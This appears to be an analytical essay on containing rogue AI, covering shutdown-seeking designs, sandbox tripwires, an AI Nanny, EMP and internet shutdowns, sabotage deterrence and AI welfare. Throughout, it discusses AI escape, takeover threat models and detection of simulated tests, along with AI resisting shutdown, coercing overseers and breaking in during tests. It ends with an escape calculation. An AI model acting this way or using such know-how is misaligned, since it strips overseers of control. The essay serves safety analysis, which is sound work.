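Perhaps people wouldn't need to overpower a containing AI if it had no reason to continue after finishing its job. LeCun's destroyer has a single purpose, but it could still be hard to retire, because even a narrow goal can be endless. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes an AI that has to make at least 1,000 paperclips. It makes a million to be safe and is 99.999% confident of success, but it can always become slightly more confident by making or checking more.

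This problem would be severe for a hunter, because it could never inspect every disk. After deleting all the copies it could find, it would still have a reason to keep searching, to hold on to the computers it had broken into, and to stop people from switching it off before it was certain that no copies remained.

A time limit is more promising. A hunter that cares only about the next 30 days gains nothing by surviving until day 31. Goldstein and Robinson think goals with a deadline may be especially resistant to endless checking, though an AI that is unsure of the date might carry on. But a hunter could do enormous damage in 30 days, and a rogue AI that knew about the limit could hide until it passed. Overseers could launch a new hunter each month, which would at least give them regular chances to reconsider.

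Goldstein and Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would make shutdown difficult for it to achieve, then offer to shut it down in exchange for useful work. Once shut down, the AI can't keep checking that it has achieved its goal.

Conitzer (2026) develops this into a safety device in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. The AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal, if it can't achieve that, is to be helpful. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button in the space between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it. An AI that became dangerous would therefore reach the button before it could escape the outer sandbox. The button acts as a tripwire, and the AI has no reason to avoid it because its primary goal is to be shut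 down.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that people who used this device would never create a dangerous AI, provided that four things were true for every dangerous level of ability:

- A lower level of ability is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before trying anything stronger.
- That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
- Developers then stop making stronger AIs.

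Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". The last one may be the least realistic, since developers could reinforce the inner sandbox and try again. OpenAI's staff restarted their tests after earlier warning signs, and they were under much less pressure than a government facing a rogue AI would be.

The device might suit a guardrail AI. A guardrail doesn't need to break out of anything, so if it acquired that ability, its owners would probably be glad if it switched itself off. They would have to make sure that the shutdown blocked the AI it was guarding instead of leaving that AI unsupervised. Conitzer also warns that people might come to depend on such an AI and then lose it when it worked out how to reach the button.

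A hunter is a much worse fit for the device, because its job requires the abilities that are supposed to set the device off. An AI that can break into well-defended computers would use that skill to reach its own button and switch itself off before it started hunting. Overseers could put the button where no software can reach it and promise to press it after the hunt. But the hunter would then have a reason to frighten them into pressing it early, and the rogue AI would have a reason to help, because it would also want the hunter switched off.

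## Would a containing AI have to police the whole world?

Even a containing AI that its owners could control would protect people only from the AIs it could reach. If one company keeps its best model boxed, another can still build a similar model without a box. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call boxing a "local" solution because it makes only one AI safe. A "global" solution has to deal with every dangerous AI that anyone might build.

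The first company's lead might not last long. Turchin and colleagues mention that the first two patent applications for the telephone arrived within three hours of each other, on 14 February 1876. Something similar may be happening with AIs that are good at hacking. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report by the think tank CSIS, most assessments suggest that China already has such models or will have them in slightly less than a year.

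A lasting defence would have to stop people from building dangerous AIs, catch those AIs before they did serious harm, or defeat them afterwards. It would have to keep working for as long as people could build such AIs, and small risks of failure add up over the years, as they do along a chain of overseers.

### Is attack easier than defence?

The offence–defence balance describes which side has the advantage when attackers and defenders have similar resources. One measure is how much a defender must spend to cancel out each dollar an attacker spends. If the defender must spend $10, a hunter AI with ten times the computing power of a rogue AI, which a government's data centres might provide, would only be evenly matched with the rogue.

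Most of the evidence comes from computer security. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that defenders have to protect every system all the time, while attackers need only one flaw. AI seems likely to make this worse at first, because it can speed up much of an attacker's work, such as finding flaws and deceiving people. Defenders' work is harder to speed up, because they have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install repairs without breaking anything. The National Academies think AI could favour defenders in the longer run by checking and repairing systems continuously, because defenders can see far more of their own systems than attackers can.

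In September 2025, the think tank CNAS found that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, but warned that this might change. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 effects that AI might have on cyber conflict and concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders.

Attackers won't necessarily win, then, but a rogue AI would have an easier job than most hackers in one respect. Someone who wants to rob a particular bank has to get into that bank, whereas an AI that just needs somewhere to run can use whichever computers have the worst protection. It could also attack in other ways, and excellent computer security wouldn't help much against an AI that persuaded someone to release a deadly disease.

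### Why good AIs might fail to stop bad ones

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop dangerous ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence. The good AGIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them with the powers they need. Some threats may also be so hard to stop once they exist that the defenders have to prevent anyone from creating them, which is much more intrusive than fighting them.

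The lack of trust could seriously handicap a good AGI. Owners who can't tell it from one that is only pretending to be good have strong reason to keep it away from important networks and make it ask permission before acting. Those restrictions would slow it down, as they would a hunter AI.

The law creates a similar imbalance. A rogue AI can steal money, blackmail people and break into any computer it can reach. A company's defender can't search a rival's servers on suspicion alone, and a government's defender has no legal authority over servers in most other countries. But a lawful defender can openly rent data centres, ask the police for help and tell the public what is happening. These advantages could easily outweigh the restrictions in a struggle lasting months, but perhaps not in one lasting hours.

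Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks the only feasible defences may be extreme ones:

- Forcibly preventing anyone from creating an AGI.
- Using friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, so people can't correct or stop them.
- Building an enormous defence system against all AGIs after one of them has caused a catastrophe.

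He isn't confident that people would adopt any of these options. Responsible people may be reluctant to use AGIs aggressively, and an imperfect version of these measures could itself be disastrous. The second option deals with the lack of trust by creating a defender that no longer needs anyone's permission, which is alarming. The third would probably have the most public support, but it only works if the catastrophe is small enough for people to recover and build something.

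How persuasive this is depends partly on what the dangerous AGI is like. In a footnote to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) writes that Byrnes concentrates on extremely violent attacks in the near future, such as an AGI starting a nuclear war. Herd thinks such attacks are less likely, because he expects the first AGIs to follow instructions and their owners to avoid an apocalypse. An AGI that still needed human power stations and chip factories would also have a reason to leave them intact, which would give defenders more time.

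### The AI Nanny

A defender with the power to stop every dangerous AI would be something close to a ruler. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) accepted this and asked what kind of ruler people should build. His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, watch the world through online and physical surveillance systems, and control a huge number of robots. Its job would be to keep people safe while they worked out how to create a superintelligence that was good for them.

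Goertzel (2012) later developed the idea in reply to Chalmers, in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*. The "singularity" is the runaway growth in machine intelligence that the Nanny would delay.

The Nanny would help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It would also have built-in limits:

- It would strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.
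- It would avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- It would listen to thoughtful people who suggested that it had misunderstood its goals.
- It would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel dislikes the idea, and compares the Nanny to government as something offensive but necessary. He reasons that nobody can realistically halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do more damage, and that people are becoming less able to monitor it. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that people could trust to improve itself.

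TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg report in *Nanny AI* that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this last point. Muehlhauser and Salamon suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. This looks like a strong objection. The ban on self-improvement removes one hard problem, keeping an AI's goals the same while it redesigns itself. But the Nanny would still need the right goals from the start, because it would already be running the world.

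Goertzel suggests that the Nanny might be more than slightly superhuman, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. Turchin and colleagues count that as superintelligence, with the same control problems as any other. They think people might be able to control a weaker Nanny that was still clever enough to police AI research. It could rely on a vast store of data and ready-made solutions instead of great reasoning ability, and its size might stop it from copying itself across the internet.

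Chalmers was more worried about the time before the Nanny takes over. He argued that a Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time one is ready, somebody will probably have an ordinary AI one level higher. A worldwide project with far more resources than any competitor might avoid this, but he doubted that countries would cooperate so closely. A single breakaway project could make the result worse than if nobody had tried.

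Asked how the Nanny would notice somebody building a smarter AI, Goertzel compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. That comparison might be fair once the Nanny is in charge, but it doesn't address Chalmers's breakaway project, which happens before any supervision is in place.

He also argued that the Nanny would have no reason to seize more power, because the usual arguments that AIs will seek power apply to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and the Nanny would have none. But the coffee robot had no rival either, and it still had a reason to disable the person who could switch it off. The Nanny's goals make this problem worse, because one of them is to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out the others. That would include a reliable way to switch the Nanny off.

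### Could people ever get rid of it?

Goertzel's Nanny would decide whether humanity had matured enough to do without it, but it would have to give up control within 200 years, a number he calls somewhat arbitrary. If people still didn't know how to create a good superintelligence by then, he suggests they could run the Nanny for another couple of hundred years. In his 2012 article, he also considers a version designed to hold back superintelligence forever.

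If people solved the problem after only 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. Goertzel thinks they could put up with this, since the Nanny would keep them alive and reasonably happy. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody might notice a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny took over, when nobody could undo the mistake.

People can sometimes get rid of a bad government because it depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who can refuse to cooperate. A Nanny with its own robots and surveillance network wouldn't need them. The rule about majority opposition is a poor substitute for that power to refuse, because it offers little protection to a minority and relies on the Nanny to judge what people would think of plans they haven't heard about. A Nanny that controlled the news could also change what the majority thought.

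Somebody might secretly control the Nanny. Goertzel considers the possibility that its developers would add an override that made it obey only them. One reason he gives for them not to is that other people might suspect it and torture them for the password. This is not very reassuring, since developers with such an override could order the Nanny to protect them. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is much better because it would make a hidden override harder to install, though many people would then need access to the most powerful machine ever built.

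The surveillance would have to be extremely thorough. If one dangerous AI project appeared each year and the Nanny caught 99% of them, it would have only a 13% chance of catching every one over 200 years. To have a 90% chance, it could miss no more than about one in 1,900. A Nanny that missed so few would also investigate many innocent people. If it examined ten million computing projects a year and wrongly suspected one in a thousand, it would investigate 10,000 harmless projects for every dangerous one.

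Herd mentions that encrypting the surveillance data might protect privacy by letting the watchers learn only what they need to know. He isn't sure this is possible. Even if it were, somebody would still have to decide what the system searched for, and a tool that finds secret AI projects could probably find secret political meetings too.

### Police for AIs only

LeCun's comparison with police whose jurisdiction covers only AIs suggests a more limited guardian. It wouldn't govern people or try to cure their diseases. It would delete a dangerous program running on a server and leave people alone.

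The boundary between policing AIs and policing people is reasonably clear when an AI has escaped and its owner wants it gone, but much less clear when the owner objects. A group that has told its AI to seize power will defend the machines the AI runs on, and a containing AI with no authority over people can't order the group to give it access. If it cuts off their electricity or breaks into their network, it is using force against them, even if its official jurisdiction covers only AIs.

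Preventing people from building dangerous AIs is more obviously policing, because until the AI exists there are only people to restrain. Turchin and colleagues think an agency that could enforce a worldwide ban would amount to a world government designed to contain AI. The agency would need the power to use force, and if one country's AI shut down another country's project, that might be an act of war.

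The guardian could watch equipment instead of people. Turchin and colleagues counted about 200 chip factories in the world in 2019, and only thousands of large data centres, supercomputers and internet hubs. Inspecting those sites would be far less intrusive than watching everyone's computer. The guardian also might not need to be very intelligent. Turchin and colleagues describe a basic version of the AI Nanny that is little more than a surveillance network enforcing a ban on self-improving AI.

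But the number of places to watch would grow if a dangerous AI took fewer chips to build. Suppose it requires 100,000 chips today, and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years, it would require about 98. Inspectors who began with a few giant data centres would then have to watch ordinary offices, and perhaps eventually people's homes.

It would help if the AI only detected suspicious activity and left all enforcement to human police and courts. People could then challenge a mistake before anybody took away their computers. But enforcement would be slower, so this arrangement suits a suspicious construction site much better than a program that can copy itself in minutes.

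### Many defenders

People may not need a single guardian AI. Turchin and colleagues describe a network of AIs that watch one another, much as an immune system watches for cancerous cells. The network would be more intelligent than any one member, so it could stop an AI that tried to break away. The members would also have different goals, so one badly chosen goal wouldn't determine everyone's future.

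A network like this would be easier to correct than a Nanny, but it might not be stable, because its members would have to keep finding cooperation worthwhile. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that the network could collapse into war or a dictatorship by one AI. It could also be too slow to stop an attack that killed everybody quickly.

Herd thinks a world with many powerful AIs could be disastrous even if every AI obeys its owner. He expects AIs that can improve themselves to spread until somebody orders one to hide, grow stronger and take over. The owners would face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. They would all be better off if everyone held back, but each would have a reason to attack, because whoever attacks first probably wins. And since this may happen only once, fear of later retaliation wouldn't restrain anybody.

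The risk of an attack rises quickly with the number of owners. If each owner has a 0.5% chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance of at least one attack within ten years is 36% with nine owners, the number of countries with nuclear weapons, and over 99% with 100 owners. Herd thinks people might survive for a while if a few governments controlled a handful of AIs, but not indefinitely.

One of Herd's readers objected that if the first attack wins, a well-meaning group could use the same advantage to stop everybody else. Herd agreed this was possible but thought decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst owner might move first. After discussing it with readers, he came to expect that the first groups with such AIs would try to stop the others anyway. He hopes they will declare a worldwide halt, use their AIs to enforce it with as little force as possible, and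 share the benefits to win over other governments. This plan is gentler than the Nanny, but it would still let a few groups decide what everybody else could build.

Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, sets out the conditions that would make such a pre-emptive move necessary. Either attack has to be easier than defence or intelligence has to matter more than material resources, and in both cases somebody has to be able to prepare the attack cheaply or secretly. Tyre thinks these conditions probably hold, but they can change. Governments can make attacks more expensive by guarding chips and dangerous materials, and make defence easier by strengthening whatever an AI might attack.

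Unlike boxes and guardrails, this kind of hardening works no matter who built the AI or whether anybody knows it exists. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents before it knew where they came from. Hardening also doesn't require an AI to rule anyone. A laboratory that stores deadly viruses could require three people to approve each release. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of them, and their decisions were independent, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading all three. Its chances would be much better if one forged order could fool them all.

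Hardening the world's defenses would be difficult because there is so much to protect. Power grids, water supplies, weapons and laboratories all have weaknesses, and an AI might need to exploit only one. Strengthening them could take many years, and a superintelligence might invent an attack that nobody had prepared for. Byrnes has good reason to doubt that hardening would be enough against such an attack.

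The National Academies are more hopeful about ordinary cyberattacks. They expect limits on access to the best models to help only for a while, because the technology will spread, and conclude that long-term security will depend more on resilience. That seems right for AIs that are roughly as capable as people. It also makes hardening a better first step than a Nanny, since a government that has strengthened its power grid can still change its other policies.

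## Could containment do more harm than it prevents?

Most ways of containing an AI could do damage of their own, though strengthening a power grid harms almost nobody. A government might wreck systems that people depend on while trying to recapture an escaped AI, or start a war by sabotaging another country's AI project. A box might hold at first, then fail once its builders had put something far more dangerous inside it. And if the AI were conscious, locking it up might wrong it.

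### A hundred and fifty warheads

The most destructive option in Vermeer's paper for RAND is detonating nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. Vermeer considers this because very few other measures would let one country damage a rogue AI's hardware so quickly over such a wide area.

Where the electromagnetic pulse is strongest, it can put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, possibly enough to destroy the small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Power lines are more exposed because longer cables pick up more energy. A pulse might therefore black out a country's hospitals while leaving many of the AI's chips intact, though the chips would need another source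 of power.

It would also take a lot of warheads. Each detonation produces fields above three-quarters of peak strength over only about 100,000 km², roughly the area of Iceland, and a bigger bomb barely raises the peak. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The detonations couldn't all happen at once, because the upper atmosphere has to recover after each one, so an AI that survived the first few would have some time to prepare for the rest.

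To any nuclear-armed country, this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and it might fire back.

Even without retaliation, Vermeer thinks the pulse would make sense only if it hurt the AI's ability to achieve its aims more than it hurt people's ability to survive and respond. Suppose people lose a fraction *h* of their capacity to respond, and the AI loses a fraction *a* of its own capacity. The ratio of people's strength to the AI's changes by a factor of

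(1 − *h*) / (1 − *a*).

If people start out twice as strong as the AI, and the pulse destroys 80% of their capacity but only 40% of the AI's, their strength relative to the AI falls to a third of what it was, and the AI ends up 1.5 times as strong as they are. The pulse improves people's position relative to the AI only if the AI loses a larger share of its capacity than they do, and even then people may have lost the electricity and water they need to live.

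Vermeer thinks a global pulse is extremely unlikely to meet all his conditions. If officials know where the AI is running, they can cut the power to that data centre or region instead.

### Switching off the internet

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage. It would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself to new computers and coordinate its existing copies. But it wouldn't delete those copies, and people would have to find and delete them without using the internet.

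Disconnecting the whole internet to isolate a rogue AI may not be possible. Networks connect at more than 1,500 exchange points worldwide, and more than 600 submarine cables are in use or planned. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private links and satellites would still carry some traffic. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but this would probably slow a rogue AI down rather than isolate it.

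Governments could instead attack the system that chooses routes for data. To do that worldwide, they would need to control nearly all the largest network companies, many of which are outside the United States.

An easier target is the internet's directory, which translates names, such as web addresses, into the numbers that computers use to find each other. Twelve organisations run its top level, nine in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers store their own copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. A rogue AI that doubled its number of copies daily would have twice as many by then.

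Attacking the internet's directory of names and numerical addresses could easily harm people more than it harms the AI. People need the names because they can't remember the numbers, but an AI can store the numbers. The attack might cut off payments, traffic control and emergency services while the AI stayed online.

Vermeer would therefore prefer countries to plan together before a crisis, so that each could act quickly against the machines on its own territory. That seems right. Cutting the power to one infected data centre does far less damage than any global measure, but somebody has to know which one is infected and have the authority to switch it off.

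### An attack with no known author

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND asked people to manage a crisis like this. In each two-hour exercise, 11 to 14 players acted as senior security officials advising the US president. Of the 50 players in total, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

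The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. They couldn't do both, and a wrong guess in the first week might have started a war with a country whose help they needed.

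Finding the source quickly may be hard. OpenAI took about ten days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to agents running on its own computers.

Once the players knew they faced a rogue AI, they suggested counterattacks ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some thought civilians should perhaps destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that they could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

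They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. They wanted a back channel to China set up in advance. CNAS (2026) reports that in May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks about AI. That channel could later become an emergency line, and it's a very easy way to reduce the risk of a mistaken war.

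RAND's designers decided what happened next, so the exercises can't show whether any of these measures would work, only how tempting drastic measures can be to officials who have no plan ready. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread that far.

### The worm that removed another worm

Digital vermin, the programs that would use up a rogue AI's computing power, could harm other users of the same computers even though they don't destroy any hardware. Vermeer compares them to a "fork bomb", a program that keeps starting new processes until a computer has no capacity left. If a rogue AI is hiding on a hospital's computer, the hospital loses that capacity too.

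Somebody tried a milder version of this idea in 2003. A self-spreading program called Welchia deleted another one, Blaster, from the computers it reached and tried to install the security update that would keep Blaster out. It was designed to delete itself the following year. But its search for more computers generated so much traffic that it clogged many of the networks it was supposed to help.

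A defensive program that rarely causes serious problems can still do widespread harm if it runs on enough computers. If it reached ten million computers and stopped an essential service on one in 10,000 of them, it would cause 1,000 failures at about the same time. Vermeer suggests that recovery could be a secondary concern in a true emergency. That's reasonable if the alternative is human extinction, but the officials in "Robot Insurgency" didn't know for the first week whether there was a rogue AI at all.

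### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments would rather stop a dangerous AI before it escapes, but the AI may belong to a company in a rival country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments contain each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

The argument is that a government would have reason to disable a rival's project if the rival were about to build a superintelligence. The rival might lose control of it, which would put everyone in danger, or keep control and be able to dominate every other country. If every government knows this, none gains much by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

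Sabotage could start with covert interference and move on to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions two rough precedents, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allies' sabotage of Nazi Germany's. It adds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and could sabotage them.

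Sabotage could escalate into war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a country might accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining permanent dominance. In a simulation game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action against the frontrunner.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country has an incentive to sabotage the other. Suppose each gains 3 if neither sabotages the other, and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gains 4 and its victim gets nothing. Each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. Root finds that adding powerful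 new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike to the model makes the situation less stable, while adding shared dangers, such as misalignment, could make cooperation possible.

Mistakes are a particular problem for this kind of deterrence because a country would have to sabotage an AI project before it succeeded, based on an estimate of how close it was, whereas nuclear retaliation is threatened for an attack that has already happened. If two governments each reviewed the other's projects once a month, and each review had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within five years would be 70%. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal acknowledges.

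Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these dangers come from the race itself. A government that expected to lose everything would consider an attack whether or not anyone had written a theory of deterrence. They think their proposals would make such an attack less likely, because governments would agree on mild responses to try first, keep talking about what they considered unacceptable, and eventually inspect each other's data centres.

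They also suggest that a large number of AIs designing their own successors with no human involvement should trigger sabotage. They don't think this trigger has to be defined exactly. For comparison, no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody has specified precisely how the United States would respond.

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that rivals would otherwise leave each other alone. It is most convincing about inspections. If inspections cut the chance of a false alarm from 1% to 0.1% per review, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years falls from 70% to 11%. And because sabotage would start with milder steps, a false alarm needn't lead to war. But the threat of sabotage works only if governments are willing to carry it out, so the plan necessarily carries some risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments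 won't accept inspections without such a threat. That may be true, but it is hard to test safely.

The plan also conflicts with building strong boxes. Foreign agents would find it hard to watch or sabotage an oracle in a concrete bunker with no network connection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which could lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A rival government might be unable to tell whether a bunker was built to contain the AI or to protect it from missiles. Letting foreign inspectors visit would help, though a company with valuable secrets would strongly dislike it.

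Some researchers at RAND prefer approaches that don't depend on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience seems less likely than sabotage to provoke anyone. But, as with hardening in general, it is doubtful whether resilience would be enough against a superintelligence.

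### The doomed climber

A box can also do harm by working for a while. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne make this argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so a fall that would have broken a few bones would kill her instead.

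Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect things to go.
3. Safety measures mean that AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four claims are true, we shouldn't make AI safer. The argument might count against a box that gives a company the confidence to build a stronger AI, but it doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

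A simple example makes the argument look strong at first. Suppose a failure today would kill 10,000 people, and the toll doubles every year as AI improves. If AI fails every two years without a box and every six years with one, the box raises the death toll of the first failure from 40,000 to 640,000.

But the first failure may not be the last. The table gives the deaths over six years.

| Case | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Total |
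|---|---|---|---|---|
| No box, and people carry on after each failure | 40,000 | 160,000 | 640,000 | 840,000 |
| No box, but people stop after the first failure | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Box | 0 | 0 | 640,000 | 640,000 |

The box saves 200,000 lives if people would have carried on after an early disaster, but leads to 600,000 more deaths if that disaster would have made them stop. On these figures, the box does more harm than good only if there is more than a 25% chance that they would have stopped. The second premise therefore depends heavily on what people would learn from a smaller disaster.

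Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider a similar objection. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it means that the first successful attack will be much bigger, but it is plainly the right thing to do. They accept this, but reply that AI is different because we can't be sure the later disasters will happen regardless of what we do. For example, losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

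That might happen with AI, and the incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI restarted its tests after early warning signs, but its later disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Those failures happened despite the boxes, and they taught people something without killing anyone. A box with good tripwires might produce more lessons like these, since it can stop an escape before the AI does any harm and leave a record of how the AI attempted it.

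The first premise is also weaker than it looks. If the risk of failure is 10% every year, failure is certain eventually, but if the risk starts at 10% and halves each year, the chance that AI ever fails is only about 19%. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can keep improving so quickly, because every measure relies on fallible people and devices at some point. They compare near-perfect safety to hitting an ever smaller bullseye, while causing damage takes no such precision. Their doubt is reasonable, and if the yearly risk stopped falling at 1%, there would still be a 63% chance of failure within a century. But if people stopped building stronger AIs once they reached a level they could contain, failure might never happen.

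Some measures also make a failure less severe. The philosophers concede that attaching handles to the cliff could be a good idea, because the climber can grab one while falling. They are less hopeful about mitigation in general. A measure that limits damage might still delay failure until AI is more powerful, and nothing can bring back people who have died.

Whether a box does more harm than it prevents depends on how its owners use it. If a company treats a successful test as permission to build a stronger system, the box can lead to a more damaging failure. If the company uses the box to find out when to stop, and does stop, a failure would do less damage. The argument therefore fails as a case against all containment, but it is a good warning about companies that treat every success as a reason to build stronger systems.

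### When the test does the damage

Developers who use a box to decide when to stop must run tests, and the tests themselves can do harm. The hypothetical harm checker in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof had to run in isolation for this reason. The risk is also a serious practical problem for developers. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 all happened during tests of the agents' hacking ability.

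A test is worth running only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose releasing an untested AI has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and testing would catch 80% of the dangerous cases. If the test itself has a 0.5% chance of causing the same disaster, the total risk falls from 1% to about 0.7%. If the test has a 0.9% chance of causing it, the total risk rises to about 1.1%, so releasing the AI untested would be safer than testing it, and not building it would be safer than either.

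Making a test more realistic tends to make it more informative but also more dangerous. AISI's agents could reach real targets because their tests included real internet access. A simulated internet would be safer, but a capable AI might recognise it and behave well until it was released.

Deceiving the AI creates another risk. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation. An AI that believes this has less reason to hold back, so a gap in the box can do more harm. Developers could tell the AI to treat every target outside a short list as real, whatever else it is told. They can also start with weaker models and smaller tests, but this works only if ability grows gradually enough for problems to appear in the weaker models first.

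### What people might owe a prisoner

All these harms fall on people, but confinement might also harm the AI. That depends on whether the AI is a moral patient, meaning something whose interests matter for its own sake, as a person's or a dog's do. In *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) observe that some safety measures, such as constraint, deception, surveillance and alteration, would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans or other animals. They conclude that keeping people safe from AIs is in moderately strong tension with treating AIs well.

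A thorough box isolates the AI, tempts it with traps, records its thoughts and resets its memory. If the AI thought a million times as fast as its overseers, as in Vinge's thought experiment, it would do about 83,000 years of thinking in a month of testing. Nobody knows whether the AI would experience that month as 83,000 years, or whether it would experience anything.

The harm containment could do also depends on the number of copies. Suppose a company confines a million copies of an AI that has a 1% chance of being conscious. The expected number of conscious prisoners is 10,000, but because the copies are alike, most likely none would be conscious, and there is a small chance that the company would be imprisoning a million conscious beings.

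Mustafa Suleyman, who wants developers to put containment first, rejects this concern. In 2025 he called work on AI welfare premature and dangerous, and urged developers not to build AIs that seem conscious. Avoiding the problem this way would be ideal, but in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024), Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad say it may be unrealistic to expect people never to create AIs that deserve moral consideration. An AI designed not to seem conscious might also be conscious anyway, and its mistreatment would then be harder to notice.

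A better defence of boxes is that confinement can be justified even when it harms somebody innocent. Governments quarantine people who have dangerous infections, even though they have done nothing wrong. If releasing an AI might kill millions of people, its interest in freedom doesn't outweigh their interest in staying alive. But a quarantine should last no longer than necessary and be no harsher than the danger requires, and the people in it should be treated decently. By that standard, holding an AI for a series of tests is much easier to defend than keeping an oracle locked up forever because its answers are profitable.

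Confinement might also do no harm to an AI that doesn't want to leave. An AI that only wanted to answer questions might be content as an oracle. Some people would find it disturbing to create a mind that enjoyed its imprisonment, but they would be objecting to how its makers designed it, and releasing it wouldn't address that.

### Something to lose

Confinement can affect the behaviour of any AI with goals it could pursue better outside, whether or not the AI is conscious. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people and misaligned AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI that could gain from years of trade with people would have more to lose by attacking them.

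The same reasoning applies inside a box. Suppose the AI values staying in the box at *c* and a successful escape at *V*, and a failed attempt leads to deletion, which it values at zero. If an attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the AI does better by trying to escape whenever

*sV* > *c*.

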